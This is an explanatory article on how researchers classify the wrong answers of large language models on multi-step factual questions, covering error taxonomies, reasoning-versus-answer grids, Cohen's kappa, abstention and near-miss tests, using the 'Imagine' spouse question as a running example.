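# Classifying the errors of large language models on multi-step factual questions

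## What a multi-step factual question is and how an answer can be wrong

A multi-step factual question, also known as a multi-hop question, requires two or more facts to answer. Each fact may be needed to find the next, or the facts may need to be compared, as in a question about which of two films came out first. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get some of these questions wrong. Researchers usually measure the models' performance by the share of right answers, which doesn't explain the failures, so they also sort the wrong answers into types. This sorting is difficult in several ways, most of which can be shown with a nine-word question.

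In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) gave models the question "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" as a sentence to complete. They write each fact as a triple of a source entity, a relation and a target entity: (Imagine, performer, John Lennon) and (John Lennon, spouse, Yoko Ono). A hop is one step from a known entity or value to the next through a single fact, so this question has two hops. John Lennon is the bridge entity, the intermediate answer that ends the first triple and begins the second. The question doesn't name him, so the model has to supply him. Biran and colleagues built 82,020 questions on this pattern by joining triples from Wikidata, a public database of facts.

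The reference answer is the answer that a dataset counts as correct, here Yoko Ono, and the reference chain is the sequence of facts leading to it. The chain's length depends on what counts as a hop. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues, 2025) supplies a set of documents with its questions and counts one hop for each new document that the model draws on. By this count, the Imagine question would take only one hop if a single encyclopedia article named both Lennon and his wife, though it would still take two facts.

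Many models write out steps before they answer. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, distinguish the query, the reasoning trace and the answer. The trace is the written steps, and for the Imagine question two short sentences would be enough. Real traces are less direct. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) gives an example in which a small model with a search tool has to name the song that Paul McCartney wrote for the performer of "Valotte". The first search returns Julian Lennon, the correct bridge. The model then writes that "Valotte" probably refers to a different song of his, "Too Late for Goodbyes", looks up that song's performer, gets Julian Lennon again, and goes on to the right answer, "Hey Jude". Researchers often process thousands of such outputs with a judge model, a language model that grades answers or assigns error labels to them.

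### Five replies to the same question

A model that replies "John Lennon" has made the first hop and stopped at the bridge. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs*, call this incomplete reasoning and found it in 36% of 200 two-hop examples with LLaMA-2-7B, a small model that Meta released in 2023. Asked for the head of state of the country where the artist ORLAN holds citizenship, the model answered "France" instead of "Emmanuel Macron". Models have improved a lot since then, so the rate is out of date. The type remains useful because the wrong answer is a point on the reference chain, so even a simple program can recognise it.

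"Linda McCartney" is a same-category error. It names a wife, as the question requires, but Paul McCartney's instead of John Lennon's. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) calls a similar type of hallucination, the general name for false or unsupported model output, an entity error. The answer gives little indication of where the model went wrong. The model may have taken Paul McCartney for the performer of Imagine and then named his wife correctly, or it may have identified Lennon correctly and then confused the wives of the two Beatles. It may also never have identified a bridge, and instead produced a name that often appears near the words "Beatles" and "wife".

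"1971", the year in which Lennon released Imagine, is an answer of the wrong category because the question asks for a person. It suggests a misread question more than a gap in knowledge about Lennon's marriages. Categories are not always this clear. For *CulturalRiddles*, Nguyen, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected riddles from native speakers of 51 languages. One German riddle asks for the name of the German 9/11, and the reference answer is "Schicksalstag", the "day of fate" that falls on 9 November. The reply "9. November" was classified as "right category, wrong entity", although the riddle asks for a name and the reply is a date. Under a slightly narrower definition of category, it would have been a wrong-category answer like "1971".

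Suppose a model writes "John Lennon performed Imagine, and his wife was Yoko Ono" but then gives "Linda McCartney" as its answer. This error is "correct reasoning, wrong answer", in which the written steps are right and lead to the reference answer, but the stated answer differs. Without the trace, a reader couldn't distinguish it from the plain same-category error above. *MindTopo* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, has a similar label for outputs whose reasoning reaches one conclusion while the answer field contains another. That label also covers cases where the reasoning is wrong, and *MindTopo* classes them all as failures to follow instructions rather than failures of spatial ability.

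The last reply, "Cynthia Powell", is not clearly a mistake. Powell was Lennon's first wife, and he married Yoko Ono in 1969. The question gives no date, so both women are correct answers if "spouse" means anyone Lennon ever married, but only Ono is correct if it means his wife when the song came out. Read strictly in the present tense, the question has no answer, because Lennon died in 1980. The bridge is also open to dispute, since every singer who has recorded a cover of Imagine is a performer of it.

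Such a case is hard to classify under error schemes. *LongSearchEval* (2026), a test of web search by language models, defines a wrong entity as one that the model has substituted for the target or merged with it. It defines a constraint violation as an intended entity that fails an eligibility condition. Linda McCartney is plainly a wrong entity. Powell married the right man, and if she fails at all, it is on a condition about time that the question doesn't state.

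How often a valid answer differs from the reference depends on the test. Nguyen and colleagues used automatic rules and the verdicts of native speakers to assess 132,940 model responses, and classified 6.16% as valid answers that differed from the reference. Riddles leave more room for alternatives than database facts do, so the rate for questions like the Imagine one is probably lower. Test questions can also contain errors. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, Beesetty (2026) found two translated maths problems that had lost a clause, so the questions no longer matched their reference answers. In both situations, a grader who trusts the reference will record a model error, although the ambiguity or fault lies in the test.

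### Right or wrong reasoning, right or wrong answer

Trace and answer can each be right or wrong, which gives a grid of four cells. All four are possible for the Imagine question.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Right reasoning** | Trace: John Lennon performed Imagine; his wife was Yoko Ono. Answer: Yoko Ono | Trace: John Lennon performed Imagine; his wife was Yoko Ono. Answer: Linda McCartney |
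| **Wrong reasoning** | Trace: Paul McCartney performed Imagine; his wife was Yoko Ono. Answer: Yoko Ono | Trace: Paul McCartney performed Imagine; his wife was Linda McCartney. Answer: Linda McCartney |

An accuracy score depends only on the column, so it gives full credit to the bottom left cell, where two false statements happen to cancel out. That cell is labelled "lucky guess" in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) and "Fortuitous Correctness" in *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), a study of logic puzzles. How many answers fall in the cell depends on how easy the right answer is to guess. In *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025), about 96% of the flawed outputs that the model Gemma gave to one set of true-or-false questions combined a right choice with wrong reasoning. Random guessing would get about half of such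 questions right. But invalid reasoning can also accompany correct answers on open questions. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a benchmark on which invalid traces with correct answers reached 51.8% for olympiad-level mathematics.

A model is unlikely to guess "Yoko Ono" by chance, but it can produce the name by association. Biran and colleagues therefore tested each model on shortened versions of the question. If a model answered "Yoko Ono" to either "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is", they excluded the question for that model, because a correct answer to the full version would not show that the model had identified Lennon first. The check doesn't require written reasoning, so it can be used on models that answer immediately.

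*PHANTOM RECALL* applies the same grid to single steps. Annotators split each step into a premise and a conclusion. A right premise with a wrong conclusion is a "Deductive Failure", and a wrong premise with a wrong conclusion is a "Compounded Failure". In the bottom right cell above, the step from Paul McCartney to Linda McCartney is a compounded failure. The inference is sound, but an earlier error made its premise wrong.

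In any such grid, the line between right and wrong reasoning is hard to draw. The "Valotte" trace contains both correct hops, but also the false statement that the question probably means another song. A strict reader would put the output in the bottom left cell and a lenient one in the top left, even though they agree about the facts.

### One error, several labels

Labels also differ in what they describe. Some describe the form of the answer, such as a wrong entity, a wrong category or a bad format. Others name the step that failed, such as the first hop, the second hop or the final statement. Others give a cause, such as missing knowledge or a misread question. All three kinds of label can apply to the same answer. The output in the bottom right cell is a same-category error by form and a first-hop error by location, and its cause may be that the model has the wrong performer stored for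 the song.

In examples from Li and colleagues, LLaMA-2-7B gave the United Kingdom or Italy as the nationality of the American singer Donna Summer, Los Angeles or New York as the capital of the United States, and Italy where the reference answer was England. These answers are all places of roughly the kind the question asked for, so a classification by form would put them in one large group. Li and colleagues instead sort them into three types, with shares of 15%, 14% and 12%, because they concluded from the model's internal activity that the bridge had failed to appear, had appeared too late, or had been outweighed by a shortcut from the person in the question straight to a country.

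A scheme that mixes kinds of label but allows only one per answer can misstate how often each error occurs. *LLMEval-Fair* (2025) has five categories: gaps in disciplinary knowledge, misunderstanding, errors of logic, factual inaccuracies and failures of format. When several fit, it uses the one that comes first in a fixed order, which starts with knowledge gaps and ends with format. A reply that rests on missing knowledge and also breaks the required format therefore counts only as a knowledge gap, so format failures look rarer than they are. A different order would give different percentages for the same replies. Such overlap can be common. In Beesetty's maths data, 50.1% of failures showed evidence for more than one category.

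### Three ways of classifying an error

Comparison by rule needs only the model's output and the reference chain. A program checks whether the answer matches "Yoko Ono", then whether it matches the bridge, "John Lennon", and then whether a database lists it as a person. These checks are enough to distinguish the answers "John Lennon", "Linda McCartney" and "1971". For outputs with a trace, Lee and Hockenmaier describe how to treat each step as an arrow from one entity to another and compare the arrows with the reference chain. The comparison checks whether the starting entities occur in the query, the relation is right, the steps come in order, and each step belongs to the chain.

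Rules take little compute and give the same result every time, but they repeat every error in the reference. A rule-based program would put the answers "Cynthia Powell" and "Linda McCartney" in the same category. Rules are also sensitive to wording. Exact matching against the reference missed about 47% of the responses that Nguyen and colleagues eventually scored as correct.

Asking the model further questions can provide evidence that its original output does not contain. Biran and colleagues had models complete "The performer of Imagine is" and "The spouse of John Lennon is" separately. If a model gets both right but fails on the question that combines them, this suggests that it failed to combine the facts rather than lacked them. Some researchers instead show the model a list of options to see whether it recognises the answer it did not produce. These methods require access to the same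 model, so they cannot be used on stored outputs if its maker has withdrawn it.

If a model has shown that it knows each separate fact, a wrong answer does not necessarily mean that it failed to combine them. *Composition Collapse* (2026) reports on 251 such wrong answers, of which 181 were failures to combine the facts. In the other 70, the reasoning was largely correct, but the answer was malformed or the scoring was at fault.

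The remaining method is to have a person or a judge model read the trace and identify the error. It suits free prose, where the steps do not line up neatly with triples, and it is the most direct way to find correct reasoning with a wrong answer. However, the trace alone may not reveal the cause of an error. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* includes a "knowledge gap" label for a model that lacks the knowledge a problem needs. The statement "Paul McCartney performed Imagine" may suggest such a gap, but a model that has the correct fact could write the same thing by mistake, and only a further question could distinguish the two cases. A trace also need not show how the model reached its answer, and the same scheme has a label for reasoning that seems to have been made up afterward.

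### Cohen's kappa

Readers of traces also disagree with one another, so researchers often have two raters label the same items and report how far they match. The plain percentage of matches overstates their agreement. As McHugh (2012), in *Interrater reliability*, recounts, the statistician Jacob Cohen pointed out that raters who do not know the right answer and merely guess will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. In the notation of *Appendix B (Cohen’s Kappa)* the formula is

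κ = (Pr(a) − Pr(e)) / (1 − Pr(e))

Pr(a) is the share of items on which the raters agree. Pr(e) is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. It is calculated by multiplying the two raters' shares for each label and adding up the products. The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance.

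*Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a statistics text, describes one observer who answers "No" in most cases and another who answers "No" every time without looking at anything. They agree on 80% of cases, but chance agreement is also 80%, so kappa is 0. The first observer also agrees with a third on 68% of cases, although their ratings are unrelated. This is the agreement expected by chance if both answer "No" in 80% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68).

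Correcting for chance agreement makes kappa sensitive to how common each label is. Suppose two raters sort 100 wrong answers into "same-category error" and "other", and agree on 90. If each rater uses the two labels equally often, chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is 0.80. If each labels 80 answers as same-category errors, kappa drops to 0.69. If each labels 95 that way, chance agreement is 0.905 and kappa is slightly negative, because the raters never agreed on which answers were "other". A kappa is therefore hard to interpret without the label counts.

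In the riddle data, pairs of native speakers reached a kappa of 0.80 on whether an answer was correct. On which of 13 response types it belonged to, they reached between 0.31 and 0.41, depending on whether near matches earned partial credit. Kappa does not correct for mistakes that both raters make. Nguyen and colleagues' two judge models agreed closely on correctness but also shared about two-thirds of their errors.

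### What the labels are for

Classifying errors is useful because different errors call for different remedies. If a model has not learned who performed "Imagine", further training or a search can supply the fact. If it can recall both facts but cannot combine them, more facts will not help much. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) describes models that could name a person's friend and, when asked separately, give that friend's birthday, but in most experimental settings could rarely give the birthday when a single question asked for both steps. Writing out the steps may help with this kind of error. If the trace arrives at Yoko Ono but the answer line gives another name, checking that line against the last step would catch the mistake, without new facts or better reasoning.

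*Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization* (2026) turns error labels into instructions by adding separate guidance for different error types to the prompt. To prevent broken chains, the prompt tells the model to split the question into steps and solve them in order. To prevent answers that are too general, it tells the model to recheck the question for words such as "symbol", so that the model answers "O" and not "Oxygen" when asked for the symbol for oxygen.

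*When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) examines systems that search for documents in several rounds. It separates cases in which the system never found the needed evidence from cases in which the retrieved documents contained the right entity but the model chose another one, answered vaguely, or merged several entities into one. Better searching can fix only the first kind of error. Some of the models tested still failed after retrieving the evidence for every hop, and their main obstacle was turning the documents into a final answer.

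## Counting wrong entities of the right category

A same-category error is a wrong answer of the kind the question asked for. *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs* (Jourlin, 2026) gives one count of such errors for HotpotQA, a dataset of 113,000 questions that take at least two hops. Jourlin drew 500 questions at random and tested them on six versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, trained on sets of between 10 and 3,000 HotpotQA examples. All six versions failed on 181 of the questions. He then put those 181 to compressed versions of eight other models with 14 to 32 billion parameters. The best, GPT-OSS-20B, answered 17.7% correctly and the weakest 6.1%. At least one of the eight was right on 57 questions, and all eight failed on the other 124. The paper divides those 124 into four categories.

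| Category | Questions | Share | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge gap | 64 | 51.6% | Little-known facts that the models never met in training |
| Numerical reasoning | 32 | 25.8% | Questions whose answer is a date or an exact number |
| Format mismatch | 18 | 14.5% | Answers with some F1 credit but an EM of 0, for example because they use another name or level of detail |
| Entity confusion | 10 | 8.1% | "Correct semantic type, wrong instance" |

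Exact match (EM) is 1 if the answer has the same wording as the reference answer and 0 otherwise. F1 measures how many words the two share. Judging by its description, entity confusion means giving a wrong entity of the right category, and it is the rarest of the four error types. Jourlin concludes that a lack of factual knowledge limits these models more than a lack of reasoning does. The models are small, so the counts would not carry over to the leading commercial ones even if the classification scheme were sound.

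### Who assigned the labels

Jourlin does not say who or what sorted the 124 questions. He gives no procedure, second rater or agreement figure for the HotpotQA table, though he reports examining 50 errors by hand for a different task in the same paper, extracting relations from text. *SYNSYNTH+* (Jourlin, 2026), the guide to the paper's repository, lists 27 scripts, none with a name that refers to sorting these errors. The labels may come from Jourlin, a judge model, or a rule applied to the scores.

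It is also unclear what the labels describe, because each question has one label but eight answers (992 in all), and the models may fail in different ways. If a question asks for the spouse of the performer of Imagine, one model might answer "Linda McCartney", another "1971", and a third might produce nothing usable. Unusable output seems to have been common. The "JSON%" column shows 77.3% for Gemma-4-26B and 81.2% for Qwen3.5-27B. This is probably the share of outputs that the scoring program could not read, because both models' reasoning chains average less than one step and both produced almost nothing readable on the relation task. If so, "all eight models failed" often means that six failed and two gave no readable answer, which none of the four categories covers.

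Jourlin calls the 124 questions "unsolvable", but models answered at least 27 of them correctly in his later runs. He ran three of the eight models five times each on the 181 questions, with some randomness in the output, and at least one of the 15 attempts was right on 84 questions. The eight models had previously solved only 57 between them, so at least 27 of the 84 were among the 124. A few of these correct answers may have been lucky. But for any of the 27 questions labelled "knowledge gap", the claim that the fact was absent from pre-training is doubtful.

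### A cause and a form in the same table

"Knowledge gap" describes the cause of an error and "correct semantic type, wrong instance" describes the form of the answer, so the same error can fit both labels. For example, a model that never learned whom Lennon married might name another musician's wife. The table allows only one label per question, and Jourlin gives no rule for choosing between the two.

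The numerical category, with 17 questions about dates and 15 about quantities, has the same problem. If a question asks for a year and the model gives the wrong one, the answer is the wrong instance of the correct type. Jourlin attributes these failures to the models' weakness at recalling exact numbers, which would also make them knowledge gaps, and neither description involves much reasoning.

The 8.1% is therefore only a lower bound on the share of wrong answers that keep the right category. If every answer in the numerical group was a number or date of the kind asked for, the share rises to 42 of 124, or 34%. If the answers in the knowledge-gap group were also of the right kind, it rises to 106 of 124, or 85%. The table is compatible with any share between 8.1% and 85%.

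The conclusion about reasoning has a similar weakness. Elsewhere, Jourlin lists the most frequent errors on multi-step questions, and the first is an interrupted chain, in which the model makes the first hop and fails at the second. The four-way table has no category for this. If a model knew both facts but failed to combine them, the error would have to go under another heading, most likely "knowledge gap". Jourlin is also unclear about whether the models were given the supporting text. He attributes the ceiling to context missing from the dataset, which suggests that they answered from memory, but in his list of frequent errors he mentions intermediate facts that are absent from "the provided supporting facts". If the models did have the supporting text, some of the errors counted as knowledge gaps are failures to read it.

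Jourlin also raised the share of knowledge gaps and lowered the share of entity confusions by keeping only the 124 questions that all eight models failed. An entity confusion is often peculiar to one model. If each of the eight had an independent 30% chance of confusing two people on some question, the chance that all eight would do so is 0.3 to the eighth power, or less than one in 10,000, so the question would almost never be kept. A question about a fact too obscure for any of the eight to have learned would always be kept. Real models share training data and are far from independent, so the effect is weaker, but it works in the same direction.

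### Right answers in the wrong words

The 18 format mismatches may not be errors. Jourlin gives the example of "NBC" against "National Broadcasting Company" and infers that exact match understates what the models can do. His inference is reasonable, since exact matching also missed many correct responses in the riddle data of Nguyen and colleagues.

The description of the category does not fit the example, though. F1 combines precision, the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference, with recall, the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer:

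F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Reference answer | Model's answer | A reader's verdict | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Broadcasting Company | NBC | Right | 0 |
| Yoko Ono | John Lennon was married to Yoko Ono | Right | 0.44 |
| Julian Lennon | John Lennon | Wrong | 0.50 |

"NBC" has no word in common with the full name, so its F1 is 0, and a rule that looks for partial F1 would miss it. The same rule would catch "John Lennon" where the reference is "Julian Lennon", which is a same-category error, and would score it higher than a wordy correct answer. If a program assigned this label by F1, some of the 18 are probably confusions between people or places with similar names. If a person assigned it, they used a different criterion from the one described in the table. The boundary between "format mismatch" and "entity confusion" is therefore uncertain in both directions,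 and because the smaller group has only ten cases, moving a few would change its share a great deal.

### How often a guess has the right category

A count based only on whether each wrong answer is the kind of thing the question asked for would need a baseline, because a guess is usually of the right kind too. If a question starts with "who", almost any guess is a person.

Take 100 wrong answers, of which 60 are to questions about a person, 25 about a place and 15 about a year, and suppose that 90 of the 100 are of the right category. One baseline comes from shuffling the answers among the questions. If the answers have the same mix of people, places and years as the questions, the expected share of matches is

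0.60 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.445

or about 45 in 100. Corrected for chance in the same way as Cohen's kappa, the model's result is (0.90 − 0.445) / (1 − 0.445) = 0.82. It clearly takes account of what it was asked.

A program that reads only the question word and then draws a random person for "who", a random place for "where" and a random year for "when" would get 100 out of 100 without using any information about the subjects. The model's 90 is slightly poor by comparison. The count is evidence that the model understood the questions, but not that it came close to the answers.

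A narrower category gives more information. On a list of 10,000 well-known people, only eight might be women other than Yoko Ono who have married a Beatle. A random draw from the list would pick one of them 0.08% of the time, so if a model names Linda McCartney, luck is probably not the explanation. But raters have to fix the category before they look at the answers, because nearly every wrong answer shares some narrow category with the right one (both were born in the 1930s, say, or both have published a book of poems).

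Models also tend to produce common names more often than others, so the best baseline probably comes from the same model. The shortened questions that Biran and colleagues used to detect shortcuts would provide one. If a model completes "The spouse of the performer is" with "Linda McCartney", the same answer to the full question is little evidence of what it knows about Imagine.

Repeated sampling would also help distinguish false beliefs from guesses, since a model with a settled false belief should give the same wrong name each time, while one that is guessing should vary its answers. On 46% of the 181 hard questions, GPT-OSS-20B gave the same answer at least four times out of five, and in nearly four-fifths of these cases the answer was wrong. Jourlin takes this as a sign that agreement between samples can indicate a shared error. The repetition also makes blind guessing a less plausible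 explanation for those answers, although a model may make the same guess repeatedly.

### Entity and relation errors

The wrong-entity label predates work on multi-step questions. It comes from research on hallucination in longer texts, starting with summaries, where Pagnoni and colleagues (2021) classified errors by comparison with the source text. Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, extended such schemes to text without a source, which has to be checked against the web. Their six error types are entity, relation, contradictory sentence, invented thing, subjective claim and unverifiable claim. Twenty students marked the errors in 600 responses from ChatGPT and two Llama 2 models, with two students to each response.

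Under Mishra and colleagues' definition, a sentence has an entity error if changing a single entity would make the whole sentence correct. In a relation error, the entities are right but a verb, preposition or adjective connects them wrongly, as in the statement that the footballer Lionel Messi acquired the club PSG. Entity errors made up 48.3% of all the errors that the students marked. Relation errors were rare, at 4.7% for ChatGPT and 2.8% for the larger Llama model.

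Most of the difference between the 48.3% and Jourlin's 8.1% could come from the definitions. Mishra and colleagues' example of an entity error is a wrong birthday, 12 June instead of 24 June, which Jourlin would have counted as a numerical error. Mishra and colleagues also put the names of things that don't exist in a separate type, "invented", which accounts for 14.1% of errors, although an invented chemist is still of the right semantic type where a chemist was wanted.

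Their test works for a paragraph, where it distinguishes an error in one word from a sentence that is false throughout. It is much less useful for a one-phrase answer, because nearly every error then counts as an entity error. "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is 1971" becomes true if "1971" is replaced by "Yoko Ono", so an answer of the wrong category passes the test just as "Linda McCartney" does.

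The relation type is also hard to carry over. If the correct answer is John Lennon's wife and a model answers "Julia Lennon", it has named his mother. In form this is a same-category error, since she is a person and a married woman, but in content the model has named someone connected to Lennon by the wrong relation. The answer alone is not enough to tell whether the model confused "spouse" with "mother" or only produced someone named Lennon.

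Mishra and colleagues report that trained student raters reached 75.1% agreement on whether a sentence contains an error and 60.3% on its exact type, even though they had written guidelines, could see the whole text and could look things up.

### Wrong entity or unmet condition

Later schemes for systems that search the web split the wrong-entity label further. A search often produces a real, well-documented candidate that fails one of the requirements, and it matters whether the system lost track of what it was looking for or ignored a condition. *SearchAuditor* (2026) uses "Constraint Neglect" for a model that accepts a candidate despite a mismatch with an explicit condition, and "Entity-Relation Misbinding" for a model that finds a relevant fact but attaches it to the wrong person, work, role or date. If the model only guessed the wrong name, the error is instead an "Unsupported Answer",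 which could count as entity confusion in Jourlin's table.

*LongSearchEval* applies a similar distinction, between wrong entities and constraint violations, to 1,600 runs, in which 16 models each worked on the same 100 search tasks. A judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, checked the answers against the web pages the models had cited and marked 3,374 of 7,685 answer items as incorrect. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.7-Max then reviewed the runs round by round, where a round is roughly one step of searching or reading. They flagged 6,545 rounds and assigned an error type to 6,503 of them.

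The most common type was constraint violation, with 2,124 rounds, followed by insufficient evidence with 1,782 and missing required field with 1,222. The other seven types, including wrong entity, total 1,375 rounds, so wrong entities account for at most 21% of the typed rounds.

One of the constraint violations is clear-cut, because the task asked for a membership that cost strictly less than $150 a year and the model chose one that cost exactly $150 with a required add-on. The example of a wrong entity is less clear. The model listed the Drayton Wiser HubR among smart thermostats, but a web page described it as a heating controller. Being a thermostat is a condition of the task, so "constraint violation" would also have been defensible. And if thermostats are the category, the HubR is an entity of the wrong category, which is the opposite of what Jourlin means by entity confusion. The labels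 "wrong entity" and "entity confusion" therefore cover different errors, despite their similar names.

Models alone assigned the type labels in *LongSearchEval*. When both judge models flagged a round and gave comparable types, they chose the same type 87.4% of the time. If each judge used the types in about the same proportions as the final labels, chance agreement would be around 23% and kappa about 0.84. That is high, but both models worked from identical instructions. When they chose different types, the pipeline kept DeepSeek's choice without further review.

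People checked other parts of the pipeline. One reviewer judged 946 answer items and agreed with the automatic verdict on 94.5% of them, with a kappa of 0.90. The reviewer also searched 2,642 rounds for any point at which a model explicitly committed itself to something false and found none, although the judge models had flagged 349 of those rounds. *LongSearchEval* attributes this difference to the criteria. The judges flag a round if its content conflicts with the requirements, even if the model is only looking at an unsuitable candidate on its way to a better one. This explanation is fair, but it means that the number of typed rounds, 6,503, is not the number of mistakes. Only 3,664 of the flagged rounds are linked to an incorrect answer, several may be linked to the same one, and 1,145 incorrect answers have no flagged round.

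The breakdown may still be useful for comparing models. DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash have almost the same answer score, 54.4 and 53.9 out of 100, but constraint violations make up 21% of the typed rounds for V3.2 and 34% for V4-Flash. If the labels are right, V4-Flash would gain more from a final check of its candidates against the conditions. No person has checked the labels, and DeepSeek's own larger model assigned many of them, so the difference is best treated as a lead to follow up.

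### When the options fix the category

Multiple-choice tests are an extreme case for the chance baseline. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied 7,340 multiple-choice questions from three Korean benchmarks in *KLEAR*. One asks which of four plains is not a major producer of rice, and another asks how many justices sit on the Constitutional Court of Korea, with the options 7, 8, 9 and 10. Every option is a plain in the first question and a number in the second, so practically every legible wrong answer to such questions is a same-category error when counted by form.

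Kim and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to classify 5,808 wrong answers from three Korean models by cause. Based on the models' reasoning traces, GPT-5.4 assigned each answer one or more of 13 failure types, ranked by importance. The counts include only the top-ranked type.

| Group | Wrong answers | Largest types within it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge failures | 3,422 | Wrong fact or value recalled (2,425); entity, statute or event tied to the wrong identity or attribute (575) |
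| Application failures | 1,736 | Correct rule, but its scope, condition or exception misjudged (1,401) |
| Other | 650 | Defective question (342); missing or invalid answer (262) |

The wrong-identity type accounts for 9.9% of the errors, which is close to Jourlin's 8.1% only by coincidence. In KLEAR the label means that the trace shows the model attaching something to the wrong identity, and the options in the questions already supply the category. Recalling a wrong fact or value is four times as common, and the two types are hard to separate. For example, a model that believes Linda McCartney was married to John Lennon has both recalled a wrong fact and tied a person to the wrong identity.

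Unlike the other schemes, KLEAR has a category for faults in the test, "defective question", which covers problems such as a wrong reference answer or duplicate options. The 342 answers in this category make up 5.9% of all the errors, and under Jourlin's four headings they would have counted against the models.

GPT-5.4 assigned the failure types, using model solutions it had also written as a guide. Kim and colleagues call these solutions "silver" because no expert has verified them. The solutions seem to help. GPT-5.4 answered 118 of 150 sampled questions correctly when given only the question and options, and all 150 when also given its own solution with the final answer removed. But a solution can reach the right option through a false step, and a judge that accepts the step will then misplace the error. Kim and colleagues describe human checks of the questions, such as how much knowledge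 or application each one demands, but they did not have people re-label the failures.

They ran one experiment that helps test whether the labels identify causes. On 702 questions where models had failed, they gave two of the models the required knowledge and asked again. If the labels identify causes, this should fix knowledge failures and leave application failures mostly unchanged. The two models corrected 91.0% and 84.7% of their answers where the label was a wrongly recalled fact, and 75.9% and 78.9% where it was a misjudged condition or exception. The difference is in the expected direction but small. Either stating the knowledge also helps a model apply it, or many of the application failures were gaps in knowledge that the trace did not reveal.

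KLEAR also shows how much the mix of errors depends on the questions. Kim and colleagues wrote new questions that need the same knowledge as existing ones but make it harder to apply, for instance because two rules compete. Thirty of the original questions had new versions at two levels of difficulty. For this group, application failures made up 37.3% of the three Korean models' errors on the originals, 60.0% on the middle level and 76.9% on the hardest. A percentage such as Jourlin's 51.6% for knowledge gaps therefore depends on the questions as well as the models.

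### Abstention

A model can also decline to answer, which leaves no wrong answer to classify. Two models that fail on the same questions can therefore produce very different numbers of errors to classify, depending on how often each guesses.

The missing answers are unlikely to be a random sample. Suppose two models have the same knowledge and beliefs, and both fail on the same 100 questions. On ten of them they hold a firm false belief, such as that Lennon married Linda McCartney, and on the other 90 they have no idea. The first model always answers, so it produces ten confusions and 90 guesses. The second declines whenever it has no idea, so it produces only the ten confusions. An error table would show entity confusion at 10% for the first model and 100% for the second.

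Tests often discourage models from abstaining without measuring how often they do. *LongSearchEval* instructs models to keep searching when evidence is short and not to end with a refusal. In KLEAR, models choose from a list, so they lose nothing by guessing, and a refusal would probably be counted among the 262 missing or invalid answers. Jourlin doesn't report how many of the failures on his 124 questions were refusals. Any refusals would give no answer whose form could be classified, and "knowledge gap" is the only one of his four labels that would fit them.

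Abstention also affects whether researchers test for near misses. When a model gives a wrong name, a researcher can check whether it would have recognised the right one in a list. The same test is possible after a refusal, but a researcher whose table contains only wrong answers has no reason to try it. Counting errors per 100 questions asked, and giving refusals their own row, avoids the distortion in the example above. Both models then show ten confusions and differ only in whether the other 90 questions appear as guesses or refusals.

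## Telling a near miss from a gap in knowledge

A model that can't name John Lennon's wife when asked directly may still pick Yoko Ono from a list of four women. Its first error is then a near miss. If it also picks the wrong woman from the list, the error is a gap in knowledge. In *The Shape of Wisdom*, Rana (2026) sorted the wrong answers of four small open models this way, then looked inside the models for differences between the two groups.

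The 2,256 questions come from Wikidata, and each asks for a single fact, such as "What country is Aníbal Ponce a citizen of?" The results therefore explain errors on one hop, not on a chain. For the Imagine question, they would apply to the step from Lennon to Ono, but not to how a model combines that step with the previous one. The questions share only 62 possible answers (24 countries, 16 cities, 12 languages and 10 sports), so each answer recurs across many questions.

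### The multiple-choice test

The model first answers the open question. It then gets the same question four times with four answer options, rotated so that each option appears once in every position. If the open answer was wrong but the model picks the right option in at least three of the four orders, the error is a near miss.

| Model | Open questions answered correctly | Near misses among wrong answers |
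|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58% | 54% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 67% | 52% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 48% | 6% |

The rotation guards against a preference for one letter. A model that always answers "B" is right in exactly one order and never passes. A model that guesses afresh each time has a one in four chance per order, so it passes with probability

4 × (1/4)³ × (3/4) + (1/4)⁴ = 13/256, or about 5%.

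The 6% for Llama-3.2-1B is barely above this. Taken alone, it gives no reason to think that the model recognises any of the answers it fails to produce. It doesn't show that the model lacks the facts either, because a model this small may be bad at multiple choice. One check is whether it picks the right option on questions that it answers correctly without a list. Rana doesn't report this. *Knowing Without Naming* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same three-of-four rule to vocabulary and requires a score of at least 85% on such a check. Two of its 14 models failed the check in Chinese, so it leaves those results out of the count.

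Guessing anew in each order can't explain the three larger models' shares of 52% to 60%. But a model with no knowledge of the answer may still choose the same option in every order for a poor reason, such as a country's fame. A quarter of such guesses would pass, and more would pass if the model could rule out some options.

| Options the model can't rule out | Passes with a fresh guess each time | Passes with one guess kept throughout |
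|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5% | 25% |
| 3 | 11% | 33% |
| 2 | 31% | 50% |

Suppose that Llama-3.1-8B always passes when it recognises the answer and otherwise guesses. The 60% pass rate in the table would then mean that it recognises the answer in 58% of its errors if its guesses pass 5% of the time, 47% if they pass 25% of the time, and only 20% if they pass half the time.

### Recognition by elimination

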